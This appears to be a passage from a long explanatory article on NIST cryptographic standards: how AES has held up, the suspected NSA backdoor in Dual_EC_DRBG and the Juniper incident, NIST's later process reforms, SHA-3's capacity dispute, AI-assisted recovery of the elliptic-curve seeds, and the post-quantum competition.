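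The two sides also disagreed about simplicity. NIST liked simple designs because analysts could understand them well enough to judge their strength. The Twofish team, whose own cipher was more complicated, replied that the simplest finalists, Rijndael and RC6, were also the ones in which the most rounds had been broken. The team suspected that simple ciphers would be broken once someone found the right tool.

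### How AES has held up

So far NIST's judgment looks right. After another quarter of a century of cryptanalysis, attacks that recover a 128-bit AES key still work only on versions of the cipher shortened from ten rounds to seven or fewer (Sun, List and Zhang, 2026).

One attack does work on the full cipher, but for a 128-bit key it is less than four times faster than trying every key. In *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES*, Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger (2011) show how to recover such a key in about 2^126.1 operations instead of 2^128, which would still take about 3 billion billion years at a trillion operations per second. For a 192-bit key, they need about 2^189.7 operations. In 2026, Nasr and Carlini still treated this as the best kind of attack on the full cipher in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, at least when the attacker has data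 from only one key.

By the Twofish team's definition, AES has therefore been "broken" since 2011, when an academic attack appeared. The team had warned in 2000 that even an academic attack a decade later would create havoc in many systems, but this one gave users no practical reason to stop using AES. The larger security margin would have given some users extra protection with little downside, but they have not needed it so far.

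In 2000 the seven-round attack on the shortened cipher took about 2^120 operations. A 2013 version took 2^99, and in July 2026 Nasr and Carlini, of Anthropic, reduced this to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, depending on how one counts. A language model found the improvement on its own. The older attack required guessing nine bytes of key material, and the model used the algebra behind the S-box to avoid guessing one of them. That algebra is public, whereas the reasons behind the DES tables were not public in 1977. Publishing it helped rule out a hidden backdoor but also gave attackers some structure to work with, as the Twofish team had feared.

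Nobody can run the new attack in practice. The victim would have to encrypt about 2^105 blocks chosen by the attacker, and *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) estimates that just transmitting them at a terabyte per second would take about 20 trillion years. Nasr and Carlini tested the method on a miniature version of AES and proved a key step with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

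On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so AES may or may not be among them. But they recommended moving faster to post-quantum cryptography, which replaces public-key methods rather than ciphers like AES, so the weaknesses are probably in public-key methods.

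Timing leaks turned out to be a more practical problem. An attacker can sometimes learn a key by measuring how long a device takes to encrypt, or how much power it uses. In 1999 NIST expected Rijndael to be relatively easy to defend against some of these attacks. The Twofish team thought ease of defense should not affect the choice of cipher at all, because engineers had to stop the leaks in the hardware.

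Fast AES software often looks up precomputed results in tables, and a lookup takes longer when the processor has to fetch the entry from slower memory. Which entries it needs depends on the key, so the timing can reveal information about the key. In 2005 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein recovered a complete AES key from a test server by timing its replies. Intel, AMD and other chip makers later added AES instructions that make the tables unnecessary, so the Twofish team was right that the best fix would come from hardware. In the meantime, software could follow FIPS 197 exactly and still leak its keys.

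### What AES was worth

Companies and governments adopted AES quickly. In 2003 the NSA approved it for information classified as Secret and, with either of its two longer key lengths, for Top Secret. By 2021 NIST's testing program had approved more than 5,770 implementations of AES, compared with fewer than 700 of DES over thirty years.

In 2018 NIST sponsored a study of the economic benefits, which Smid summarizes. Leech, Ferris and Scott surveyed organizations that use encryption or build it into products. They received 169 responses, but only 74 contained figures from which they could calculate benefits directly. They then made three estimates, in 2017 dollars:

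| Whose benefits the estimate covers | Benefit for each dollar of cost | Net present value |
|---|---|---|
| The 74 organizations with usable figures | $29 | $845 million |
| All 169 respondents | $70 | $8.8 billion |
| Whole industries with more than ten respondents | $1,976 | $250 billion |

The $250 billion estimate is almost 300 times the first one, so nearly all of it depends on the assumption that the respondents resembled the rest of their industries. Organizations that had gained a lot from AES may have been more willing to answer. The result also depends on what people would have used without AES, and many would have had Triple DES or a private alternative rather than no encryption. Leech, Ferris and Scott nevertheless thought that their estimates were too low. Even $29 for each dollar is an excellent return on having a good common cipher, but the study did not compare NIST's competition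 with other ways of getting one.

### Berson's lessons for nuclear hotlines

Berson, a cryptographer and former president of the field's main scientific association, wrote his account for a workshop on nuclear command and control. The participants wanted to know whether the AES project had lessons for building new hotlines between nuclear powers. Berson credits the project's success to a clear vision of the result, explicit requirements, efforts to build trust, and an existing community. Almost every entrant belonged to the same association and had attended its conferences for years, as had the main NIST staff.

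He then asks whether the people building a hotline would have the same advantages. Could they specify the technical interfaces precisely and agree on how to rank the criteria? Could governments resist subverting the project while it was under way? He is cautiously optimistic that the cryptographers would form a community, since they probably know each other already. But a hotline also needs soldiers and policy officials from hostile countries, and he expects building a community among them to be very hard.

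Berson draws these lessons from a single success, so he cannot show which of the four conditions were essential. The Clipper chip gives some support to his emphasis on trust, because it failed despite having a clear purpose and a detailed design.

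## Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard with a suspected backdoor

NIST held no competition when it chose standards for random number generators. In June 2006 it published Special Publication 800-90, which approved four generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual EC), came from the NSA. Whoever chose two of its constants could have kept a secret number and used it to predict the generator's output. Two cryptographers explained this publicly in 2007, but NIST did not tell people to stop using Dual EC until September 2013, after newspapers reported on leaked NSA documents.

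### How the generator works

A computer collects a little real randomness from unpredictable physical events, and a generator stretches it into as many bits as programs need. The generator keeps a secret number, called its state, which it updates at each step and uses to compute its output. Anyone who learns the state can compute all later outputs, so it must be practically impossible to work back from an output to the state. Programs use some outputs as secret keys but send others over the network unencrypted, for example as one-time numbers that mark a new connection.

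Dual EC does its calculations on an elliptic curve, the set of points (x, y) that satisfy y² = x³ + ax + b in arithmetic that keeps only remainders after division by a prime. Mathematicians have a rule for adding two points on the curve to get a third. Adding s copies of a point P gives the point sP. Computing sP is quick even when s has 256 bits, but nobody knows a practical way to find s from P and sP.

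The standard fixes two public points, P and Q. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe the steps of the 256-bit version. Here x( ) means the x-coordinate of a point, and s₀ is the starting state:

1. Compute the new state, s₁ = x(s₀P).
2. Compute x(s₁Q), drop its top 16 bits and output the other 240 bits, or 30 bytes.
3. If the program needs more, compute the next state, s₂ = x(s₁P), and repeat.

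### How the backdoor works

For any such P and Q, there is some number d for which P = dQ. An outsider who sees only the two points cannot find d. But someone who creates the points can pick d first and calculate one point from the other. That person can then break the generator as follows:

1. Take one 30-byte output and try all 2^16 (65,536) possible values of the missing bits. Only about half of the results are x-coordinates of points on the curve, which leaves about 2^15 candidates for s₁Q. Each x-coordinate belongs to two points, (x, y) and (x, −y), but both lead to the same answer.
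2. Multiply each candidate by d. For the right one, d(s₁Q) = s₁(dQ) = s₁P.
3. Take the x-coordinate of the result, which is the next state, s₂. Use it to predict the next output, and discard candidates whose predictions are wrong.

The Microsoft cryptographers Shumow and Ferguson tested this with their own points in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's state. An attacker who knows the state can predict all later output but cannot recover earlier output.

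The arithmetic is easy to follow on the small curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17. If Q = (5, 1) and d = 3, then P = 3Q = (10, 6). From a state of 2, the generator computes 2Q = (6, 3) and outputs the x-coordinate, 6. Its next state is 16, the x-coordinate of 2P = (16, 13). An eavesdropper who knows d and sees the 6 can find the point (6, 3) and multiply it by 3 to get (16, 13), which reveals the new state. The eavesdropper can then compute 16Q and predict the next output, 10.

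In the real standard, P was the curve's usual starting point, so suspicion fell on Q. The designers could have avoided this suspicion by using a hash function to derive Q from a published seed, which would have made it practically impossible for them to know d.

### Three standards bodies, one generator

Work on the standard began around 1998 in X9, a committee that writes American National Standards for the financial industry, but made little progress until 2003. NIST's John Kelsey, who joined that year, recalls that NIST and NSA staff eventually did most of the work. In *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, Kelsey says the points P and Q came from Dual EC's designers at the NSA. But none of the three published standards named an author for the algorithm, as *Where does Dual EC come from?* (2014) points out. It is part of Project Bullrun, a website that Bernstein, Lange and other cryptographers wrote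 to document the affair.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, already had its own draft on random numbers, which did not include Dual EC. In 2003, 19 of the 24 countries that voted approved it. The United States objected to the whole document and sent a 153-page replacement, based on the X9 draft, that included Dual EC and the NSA's points. ISO published a standard containing Dual EC in 2005, before NIST or X9 had finished theirs. Bernstein and colleagues call this a "rather blunt takeover".

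NIST developed its own version in parallel, partly because X9's drafts were not public, so academics could hardly comment on them. NIST's staff knew ciphers and hash functions well but relied on the NSA for elliptic curves. In an internal draft, later released under the Freedom of Information Act, Kelsey wrote of reaching "the limit of my competence" and asked someone such as "one of the NSA guys" to check the section.

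The case therefore counts against both direct standard-setting and consensus. NIST had the authority to refuse the generator, but it trusted the NSA. The consensus bodies, X9 and ISO, had other members who could have objected, but governments did most of the work in X9, and ISO accepted the American text. In the AES competition, entrants gained by breaking rival designs, but no one had that incentive here. NIST approved all four generators, so Dual_EC_DRBG did not have to beat the other three.

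### The warnings

Dual EC was a poor generator even without a backdoor. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2014) reports that it was about a hundred times slower than the alternatives, even when it used every known shortcut, and others put the figure in the thousands. Its supporters argued that it offered more assurance because its security depended on a well-studied mathematical problem. But NIST's draft supported this claim with only an informal discussion, not a proof, an objection that Schoenmakers and Sidorenko raised in *Cryptanalysis of the Dual Elliptic Curve Pseudorandom Generator* (2006) before the standard came out.

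The output was also slightly biased, because the generator dropped too few bits. The Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen sent NIST a paper about the bias in March 2006, and Schoenmakers and Sidorenko improved his attack in May. Gjøsteen had missed the deadline for comments, but NIST acted on other comments that arrived late.

The bias did little practical harm. Brown and Gjøsteen argued in *A Security Analysis of the NIST SP 800-90 Elliptic Curve Random Number* (2007) that it was harmless when the output served as keys. But the bias broke NIST's own requirements, and fixing it would have made the backdoor useless. If the generator had dropped half of the 256 bits, as Shumow and Ferguson later suggested, an attacker would have had to try 2^128 values instead of 2^16.

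People working on the standard also knew about the possible backdoor before NIST published it. In October 2004 Kelsey emailed Don Johnson, who had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop, to ask where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for a random private key, and anyone who knew that private key could calculate d. He added that the NSA had "kyboshed" the idea of generating Q in a way that would have avoided this, and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

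By January 2005 two employees of Certicom, a Canadian company, had described the backdoor in a patent application, along with ways to prevent it. The application became public in July 2006, but hardly anyone noticed. Ferguson told X9 about the problem in 2005. By Kelsey's account, the NSA answered that it had generated the points in a "secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices that used them to pass NIST's official tests.

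NIST compromised by adding instructions for generating other points, but it advised against using them and validated only products that used the original ones. A company that distrusted the NSA's points could replace them only by giving up the validation it needed to sell to federal agencies. NIST later told outside reviewers that it had left the design alone because the Defense Department was already using it and a backdoor seemed unlikely. It admitted that instead of asking whether this algorithm had a backdoor, it should have asked whether to approve an algorithm that could have one.

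In March 2007 NIST made the backdoor easier to exploit, possibly without knowing it. The 2006 version let a program mix extra data, such as the time, into the state before each request. An attacker could still work out s₁P, but the generator had changed s₁ before multiplying it by P, so s₁P no longer gave the next state. The 2007 version updated the state once more after each request, before mixing in extra data for the next one. The attacker could now recover that updated state and only had to guess the extra data.

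NIST said the change was meant to protect earlier output if someone stole the generator's current state. Project Bullrun's *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007* says a simpler change would have done this without helping an attacker, but considers it unclear whether anyone intended to repair the backdoor.

Shumow and Ferguson presented their attack at a cryptography conference that August, stressing that they were not accusing NIST of planting a backdoor because they did not know how Q was chosen. In November, Bruce Schneier advised readers of *Wired* not to use Dual EC under any circumstances. NIST replied that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and kept the generator. This was a weak reason to keep it, because NIST could have replaced Q with a point that nobody needed to take on trust.

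### Was the backdoor deliberate?

Documents and statements by NIST staff establish that the NSA supplied the algorithm and its points. Johnson's email is direct evidence that the NSA also opposed a safer way of choosing Q. None of this proves that the agency kept d, and nobody has published d.

The evidence of intent comes mainly from documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked to journalists. On September 5, 2013, the *New York Times*, *ProPublica* and the *Guardian* reported on a $250-million-a-year NSA program to make commercial products easier to spy on, partly by influencing standards. The *Times* wrote that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered the weakness in a 2006 NIST standard. It also reported that the agency had privately called its effort to promote the standard internationally "a challenge in finesse". The article did not name Dual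 EC, but it mentioned a flaw that two Microsoft cryptographers had found in 2007.

In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE, a toolkit that other firms build into their products. *The strange story of "Extended Random"*, a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, Cryptography Engineering, calls RSA's response "not really clear". RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, said in 2014 that the default had helped the company meet government certification requirements. But most validated products met those requirements without Dual EC.

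Richard George, a former technical director on the NSA's defensive side, said in 2014 that the agency wanted the generator in the standard for its own use and expected nobody else to choose something so slow and ugly. He added that the NSA had been happy for others to use their own points. This innocent explanation does not account for why the agency opposed a safer Q, or why it would pay a company to make the generator its default. The case for a deliberate backdoor is strong, but it is circumstantial without the memos.

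NIST (2013) responded to the news reports by strongly recommending that people stop using Dual EC, and it reopened the standard for comment. It denied that it would weaken a standard for the NSA or anyone else. On September 19, RSA told its customers to stop using the default generator (Cryptography Engineering, *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG*, 2013). In April 2014, NIST dropped Dual EC from its draft of the revised standard, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014). It published the revised standard in 2015. NIST also began a review of how it develops standards.

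NIST has been much franker about its own mistakes than about the NSA's motives. In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, from early 2015, Kelsey still described the backdoor as "possible" but called the episode a "disaster". Kelsey blamed NIST's dependence on the NSA's expertise, an editing committee that ignored or played down outside criticism, a champion for Dual EC on that committee, and poor recordkeeping.

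### How practical the attack was

An attacker needs raw output from the generator, and real software may not reveal enough of it. Checkoway and colleagues tested whether the attack works on TLS, the protocol that protects most web connections. They did not know the real d, so they replaced the standard points in four software libraries with points whose d they knew. Their results therefore apply to anyone who held the real d, but they are not evidence that someone used it.

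A TLS server starts each connection by sending 28 random bytes unencrypted, two fewer than a full Dual EC output. An attacker who has only those bytes must guess 32 bits instead of 16. Some libraries sent more random data and were much easier to break. The table gives the longest time each attack took on a 16-processor cluster.

| Library | Was Dual EC the default? | Time to recover the state |
|---|---|---|
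| RSA BSAFE for C and C++ | Yes | About 2 seconds |
| RSA BSAFE for Java | Yes | 64 minutes |
| Microsoft SChannel | No | 63 minutes, or 3 hours using only one connection |
| OpenSSL, after repair | No | About 1 second if the attacker knows the extra data, otherwise 83 minutes or more |

Most of these attacks would use less than a dollar of electricity. They also work on recorded traffic, long after the connection has ended. If the server signs with DSA or its elliptic curve version, the attacker can also predict the secret number used in a signature, calculate the server's private key and impersonate the server.

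OpenSSL needed repair because the version that had passed NIST's validation nevertheless failed its own self-test whenever someone switched Dual EC on. Probably few people, if any, ever used Dual EC in it.

Between 2006 and 2010, several people proposed extensions to TLS that would have made servers reveal more random data. An NSA employee co-wrote two of the proposals. One of these, Extended Random, could have cut an attacker's work by a factor of 65,536 compared with an attack using only 28 bytes of random data. Bernstein and colleagues found no good security reason for it. The internet's standards body never adopted any of the proposals, but RSA included code for Extended Random in BSAFE. The code was switched off in the version the researchers tested.

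### The products that contained it

By the end of August 2013, NIST listed 401 validated implementations of the generators in SP 800-90. Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* counts 66 that included Dual EC, six of which offered no other generator. Project Bullrun's *Exploitability in TLS* refers to "hundreds" of certified implementations, without explaining the difference. The number of products that included Dual EC is a poor measure of how many people used it, because most offered a choice of generators. Checkoway and colleagues scanned the internet for a mark that BSAFE for Java leaves in connections and found it on only 386 of 8 million servers. The scan would have missed servers using other libraries, and Java servers with the mark turned off.

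The clearest harm came from a product that did not use the NSA's Q. Juniper Networks makes devices for virtual private networks (VPNs), the encrypted links that organizations use to connect offices and remote staff. In 2008 it added Dual EC, with its own Q, to the devices' operating system, ScreenOS. Juniper later said this was safe, partly because ScreenOS passed the output through another generator before using it. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reverse-engineered the software and reported in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* that a programming error had prevented the other generator from ever running. The laboratory that tested ScreenOS for validation had missed the error.

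In the same release, Juniper lengthened the unencrypted random numbers that its devices sent from 20 bytes to 32, which gave an attacker enough output to recover the generator's state. Anyone who knew the d for Juniper's Q could have decrypted some of its customers' traffic. Juniper has never explained how it chose that Q, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone knew d.

In 2012 someone broke into Juniper's source code and replaced its Q with a different one. Juniper shipped the altered software to customers until December 2015, when it announced that it had found "unauthorized code". Researchers bought a Juniper device, installed a Q for which they knew d, and decrypted recorded VPN connections. The output looked equally random whichever Q was used, so no amount of testing the random numbers would have revealed the switch. Juniper's first repair restored its original Q, and the company did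 not promise to remove Dual EC until the press had covered the research.

The NSA uses the term NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", for a weakness that only it can exploit. A backdoor in Dual EC seems to fit, because it is useless without d. But the intruder at Juniper created a new backdoor in equipment that the US government itself used just by changing the constant, without having to steal anyone's d.

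## How NIST changed its process after 2013

The reports about Dual_EC_DRBG made people doubt NIST's other standards. In February 2014 NIST's director, Patrick Gallagher, asked the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a board of outsiders that advises the agency, to review how it develops cryptographic standards. The committee recruited seven experts. Ron Rivest of MIT, a co-inventor of RSA, and Bart Preneel of KU Leuven in Belgium were leading cryptographers. The others were Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, Vint Cerf of Google, Steve Lipner of Microsoft, Ellen Richey of Visa and Fran Schrotter of ANSI, the private standards organization. Federal law on advisory committees barred them from writing a joint report, so each wrote a separate one.

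### What the reviewers found

The experts had little time and incomplete evidence. They held two conference calls and one day-long meeting with NIST, whose staff answered their questions frankly. But lawyers were still clearing NIST's internal emails for release, the NSA was reviewing its own correspondence with NIST, and nobody from the NSA came to the meeting. Preneel concluded that NIST had been negligent, but could not tell whether it had knowingly helped plant a backdoor. The committee thought NIST had reconstructed the events in good faith.

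In the reports, which NIST published in July 2014, Felten writes that the agency "failed to exercise independent judgment". NIST had no expert on elliptic curves when it evaluated Dual EC, and its staff were dividing their time among many projects. Felten also blames the way NIST borrowed from X9, the financial industry's standards committee. Such committees work by compromise and will often accept a proposal that has one determined supporter and "seems harmless". NIST was supposed to reach its own judgment, but it took too much of X9's text for granted.

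The experts wanted NIST to have more cryptographers. Rivest counted "just a handful" and suggested a team of about 40. The experts disagreed more about the NSA. Lipner thought it would be shortsighted to give up the agency's advice, and Felten noted that the NSA had strengthened some earlier standards. Preneel thought that ideally the law would no longer require NIST to coordinate with the NSA. Rivest wanted NIST to ask the NSA whether it knew of weaknesses in any existing standard. If the NSA refused to answer, he thought NIST should plan to replace every standard that had significant NSA input and lacked a mathematical proof of security that outside cryptographers accepted.

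The committee itself took a middle position. It recommended that NIST hire more experts, keep better records, and hold open competitions where appropriate. It said NIST could still ask the NSA for advice but had to be able to assess and reject it. The committee also told NIST's managers to seek changes wherever the agency's required dealings with the NSA made it less independent.

### From the 2014 draft to the 2016 rulebook

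NIST had already published a draft account of its process, NISTIR 7977, in February 2014. Tanja Lange, one of the cryptographers who documented the Dual EC affair on the Project Bullrun website, wrote in *Comments on NISTIR 7977* that most of the draft described "essentially the status quo" and that NIST never admitted its procedures needed to change. Lange wanted NIST to explain how new procedures would stop intelligence agencies from manipulating a standard, to credit all contributors by name and affiliation, and to justify every change to a text. Lange also wanted NIST to keep accepting comments after publication and to answer them publicly. Lange had assumed that NIST dropped Dual EC after the 2007 warnings, and had never checked.

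Richey made a similar complaint about the draft. The final version, from March 2016, is much more specific:

| Subject | NIST's draft, February 2014 | NIST's final text, March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Transparency, openness, technical merit, balance, integrity, continuous improvement | The same six, plus global acceptability, usability, and innovation and intellectual property |
| Public comments | NIST summarizes the comments on a draft FIPS and what it did about them | NIST posts and answers every comment on a draft FIPS or guideline, and gives reasons for all substantive changes |
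| Time for comments | Typically 30 to 90 days | At least 90 days for a new FIPS, and 30 for a Special Publication or a small revision |
| The NSA's part | NIST works closely with the NSA because of its expertise and because the law requires consultation | NIST also credits the NSA for any algorithm it designed and for other significant contributions |
| Constants | No specific rule | NIST explains where the constants in a new algorithm came from |
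| Dual EC | A short history in an appendix | No mention |

NIST also promises to acknowledge comments that the NSA makes in the two agencies' monthly meetings. But the law forbids NIST to name some NSA employees, and NIST may have to withhold classified or proprietary comments. If such a comment affects a standard, NIST will make "every effort" to publish a meaningful summary. This policy only partly addresses the AES team's fear of having to reject a cipher because of a secret weakness.

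The final text also ranks the routes to a standard:

1. NIST looks for an existing consensus standard, and may adopt one if many people took part in a vigorous and well-documented process.
2. If there is none, it considers encouraging a standards body to write one.
3. Otherwise NIST writes its own, sometimes through an open competition. It considers a competition mainly when experts have not agreed on the best approach and the candidates need a lot of new cryptanalysis.

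NIST still looks to consensus bodies first, even though Dual EC reached it through a consensus committee. Government-wide policy gave it little choice. The main new safeguard is that NIST must consider how open a body's process was before adopting its work. NIST turns to competitions last, partly because they are slow and expensive.

### What NIST did not change

In a reply to the committee in early 2015, NIST reported that it had directed another $6 million to its cryptographic work, including outside research. It also promised an appeals process for people who thought it had broken its own procedures, but the 2016 text includes neither that process nor the scientific advisory board that Preneel wanted. NIST did agree to credit contributors and give reasons for changes, as Lange wanted, but it promised to answer only comments it had requested. Someone who finds a flaw years later has only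 NIST's weaker promise to "engage" with cryptographers about serious problems.

NIST's statutory duty to consult the NSA did not change. Representative Alan Grayson had proposed removing it, but it remains in the law today. NIST said it would revise its memorandum with the NSA. The agencies had already replaced the 1989 version in 2010, dropping the clause that could freeze a disputed project until the President decided but keeping the joint working group and its advance review of NIST's plans.

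### SHA-3: a change after the competition

An earlier dispute had shown that even an open competition did not settle every question of trust. In 2005 researchers found a serious weakness in SHA-1, a hash function that the NSA had designed. The NSA had also designed its successors, the SHA-2 family, which worked in a similar way, so NIST held a competition for an alternative, SHA-3. NIST received 64 entries and in October 2012 chose Keccak, from a team that included Joan Daemen, a co-designer of AES.

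Keccak keeps 1,600 bits in memory as it works through a file. At each step it mixes a block of the file into some of these bits, then scrambles all 1,600. The capacity, c, is the number of bits that the file is never mixed into directly. General attacks on the design take about 2^(c/2) operations, so a larger capacity gives more security, but it also makes the function slower, because each step takes in less of the file.

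For a 256-bit fingerprint, the version that won the competition had a capacity of 512 bits, which gave 256 bits of security against someone trying to find a file that matches a given fingerprint. In 2013 NIST proposed halving the capacity, which would have cut this security to 128 bits. Security against someone looking for any two files with the same fingerprint would have stayed at 128 bits. Each step would have processed 1,344 bits of the file instead of 1,088, almost a quarter more. For a 512-bit fingerprint, the function would have become nearly twice as fast.

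NIST had a reasonable technical case, since 2^128 operations are far more than anyone can perform. Keccak's designers supported the proposal, and NIST had presented it publicly before newspapers reported on the NSA's program that September. After those reports, though, NIST appeared to be weakening the winner of a public contest after it ended. Cryptographers protested, and in November NIST proposed returning to the original capacities. In 2015, it used them in the final standard, FIPS 202, which also includes two separately named functions with lower capacities, SHAKE128 and SHAKE256.

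There is no evidence that the NSA wanted the change, and users ended up with slower hash functions largely because they no longer trusted NIST. But the hash function competition made the dispute easy to resolve, because everyone could compare NIST's proposal with a published design that experts had spent years attacking, and that design was an obvious fallback for NIST. NIST had avoided the problem in the AES competition by leaving the winning design unchanged.

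### The elliptic-curve seeds

NIST's elliptic curves raised a suspicion that no comparison could settle. In 2000 the agency recommended 15 curves for digital signatures, all generated by the NSA. Most of the web's security came to rely on two of them, P-256 and P-384. To make each of these, the NSA took a 160-bit number, called a seed, and used a hash function to turn it into one of the constants in the curve's equation. Anyone could check that step, but the NSA never explained where the seeds came from.

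The hash function prevented the NSA from picking a curve and working back to a seed, but the agency could still have tried many seeds. Felten noted in the 2014 review that if the NSA secretly knew how to break one curve in a million, it would have had to try about a million seeds to find one. He wanted NIST to generate new curves from random numbers chosen in public. NIST replied that it knew of no attacks on the old curves and organized a workshop to discuss alternatives. In 2023 it approved some curves that outside cryptographers had designed, but kept P-256 and P-384.

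The most popular explanation was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had made the seeds in 1997 by hashing a joke. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) quotes a recollection that the joke was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas could not remember the exact words, and died in early 2023. Later that year Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, offered a reward for finding the words. A passage in Schneier's *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2023) predicted that finding them would be "a pretty devastating blow" to the theory that the curves were malicious.

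In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude, the company's language model, without mentioning the story about Solinas. Claude solved it in under 30 minutes, according to Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*. The NSA's program had used the time on the computer's clock, not a joke, to start drand48, an ordinary random number generator. The program then tried each run of 20 bytes from the generator as a seed until one gave a suitable curve. For P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, and the program used the 1,842nd candidate.

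In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes writing a separate program to check the result. Two years contain only about 63 million seconds, so the chance that using one of them as a starting time would produce a given 160-bit seed by accident is practically zero. Drand48 is far too predictable for making secret keys, but this did not matter because the seeds were always going to be public.

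The discovery leaves the NSA much less room to have cheated. If it could choose any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed, it had about a billion options, or 2^30. The method Bernstein and Lange described in 2017 for steering the choice toward a hypothetical set of weak curves required about 2^70. Valsorda considers that method completely ruled out, and now prefers the NIST curves to Curve25519, Bernstein's popular alternative.

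The program's method produces about twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the NSA skipped the rest. A billion options would also have been more than enough to find Felten's one weak curve in a million, so the clock alone does not rule out such a search. The better argument against one is that outside mathematicians have looked for more than 25 years and would probably have noticed such a common weakness. Anthropic points out that most researchers already trusted the curves.

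If NIST's 2016 rule on constants had applied in the 1990s, the NSA would have had to explain its use of drand48 and the clock, and anyone could have rerun the program. The rule can make future choices checkable, but it could not recover a record that nobody had kept. Even the full disclosure that Rivest wanted from the NSA might only have repeated the wrong story about a joke. Only evidence about the seeds could clear the old choices of suspicion. For Dual EC, the equivalent would be a reproducible account of how the NSA chose the point Q, which nobody has published.

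## The post-quantum competition, 2016 to 2026

A large quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, however carefully their constants were chosen. In 2016 NIST asked cryptographers for designs to replace both. The resulting open competition was NIST's largest, and a harder test than the AES competition because many of the candidates relied on newer mathematics. By late 2026 it had produced three standards. Researchers had also broken two respected candidates at a late stage, and an AI model had found a theoretical weakness in the mathematics behind two of the standards.

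### What a quantum computer would break

In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, discovered how a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. His method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one divides the powers of 2 by 15. The remainders are 2, 4, 8 and 1, repeating in that order, so the pattern has length four. Raising 2 to half that length gives 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. Larger numbers need one more easy step at the end.

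For a 2,048-bit number, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Shor's method makes these combinations interfere so that wrong values for the pattern's length mostly cancel out. A similar method solves the mathematical problem that DSA and elliptic-curve methods rely on, so a large quantum computer would threaten all the main public-key methods, as NIST's Chen explains in *Securing the Future Navigating the Global Transition to PQC and Crypto Agility*.

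Ciphers such as AES are much less exposed. The best general quantum method for searching keys would need about 2^64 steps for a 128-bit key instead of 2^128, but most of those steps have to run one after another, which makes the search extremely slow. Users who still worry can switch to 256-bit keys.

Nobody has yet shown a quantum computer large enough to break RSA, but estimates of the necessary size have dropped. In March 2026, according to the US think tank R Street, Google researchers estimated that breaking elliptic-curve cryptography could take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, and a team at the California Institute of Technology outlined a code-breaking machine with tens of thousands. Secrets that must be kept for decades are already at risk, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later.

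### Hiding a secret in noisy equations

Most of NIST's chosen replacements rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points that go on forever. Finding the grid point closest to a given spot is easy by eye in two dimensions, but nobody knows a fast way to do it in hundreds of dimensions from an awkward description of the grid.

Cryptographers use this difficulty through a problem called learning with errors (LWE). Suppose the secret is x = 3 and y = 5, and all arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by 17. The owner publishes some equations whose right-hand sides are slightly wrong:

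- 2x + 7y ≈ 8 (the true value is 7)
- 11x + 4y ≈ 1 (the true value is 2)
- 6x + 13y ≈ 15 (exact)

If all the equations were exact, two of them would be enough to find the secret. But the usual way of solving equations multiplies and combines them, which makes the errors grow until they hide the answer. Each possible secret would give a list of exact right-hand sides, and these lists are points of a lattice. The errors move the published values slightly off the point for the real secret, so finding the secret means finding that nearby point.

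To send the owner one bit, a sender adds up a random selection of the equations. Adding the first and third gives 8x + 3y ≈ 6. The sender transmits this equation unchanged to mean 0, or adds 8, about half of 17, to the right-hand side to mean 1. The owner works out that 8x + 3y is really 5. A received value of 6 is off by 1, so the bit is 0. A received value of 14 is off by 9, about half of 17, so the bit is 1.

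Real systems have hundreds of unknowns and use either unstructured or structured lattices. In an unstructured lattice, the numbers multiplying the unknowns are all independent. In a structured lattice, the designers generate many equations from one by shifting its numbers along and changing the sign of any that wrap around from the end to the start. This makes the calculations faster and the keys smaller, but an attacker might find a way to exploit the pattern. The smallest version of FrodoKEM, an unstructured design that entered the competition, has a public key of 9,616 bytes, compared with 800 bytes for the smallest version of the structured design that NIST chose.

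### The call, and security measured against AES

In December 2016, NIST formally called for digital signature algorithms and ways for two computers to agree on a secret key, with submissions due in November 2017. It avoided the word "competition" at first because it expected to choose several algorithms and thought the field was too young to produce one clear winner.

It also defined five security categories by comparison with AES and with hash functions, instead of asking for security in bits. Nobody knew how fast or expensive quantum computers would be, so a promise of 128 bits of security against one would have meant little. A design belongs to category 1, for example, if breaking it takes at least as much computing as finding a 128-bit AES key, by any sensible measure of computing. The table gives NIST's estimates for ordinary computers, counted in gates, the simplest operations on bits.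 Testing one AES key takes about 2^15 gates, so trying 2^128 keys takes about 2^143.

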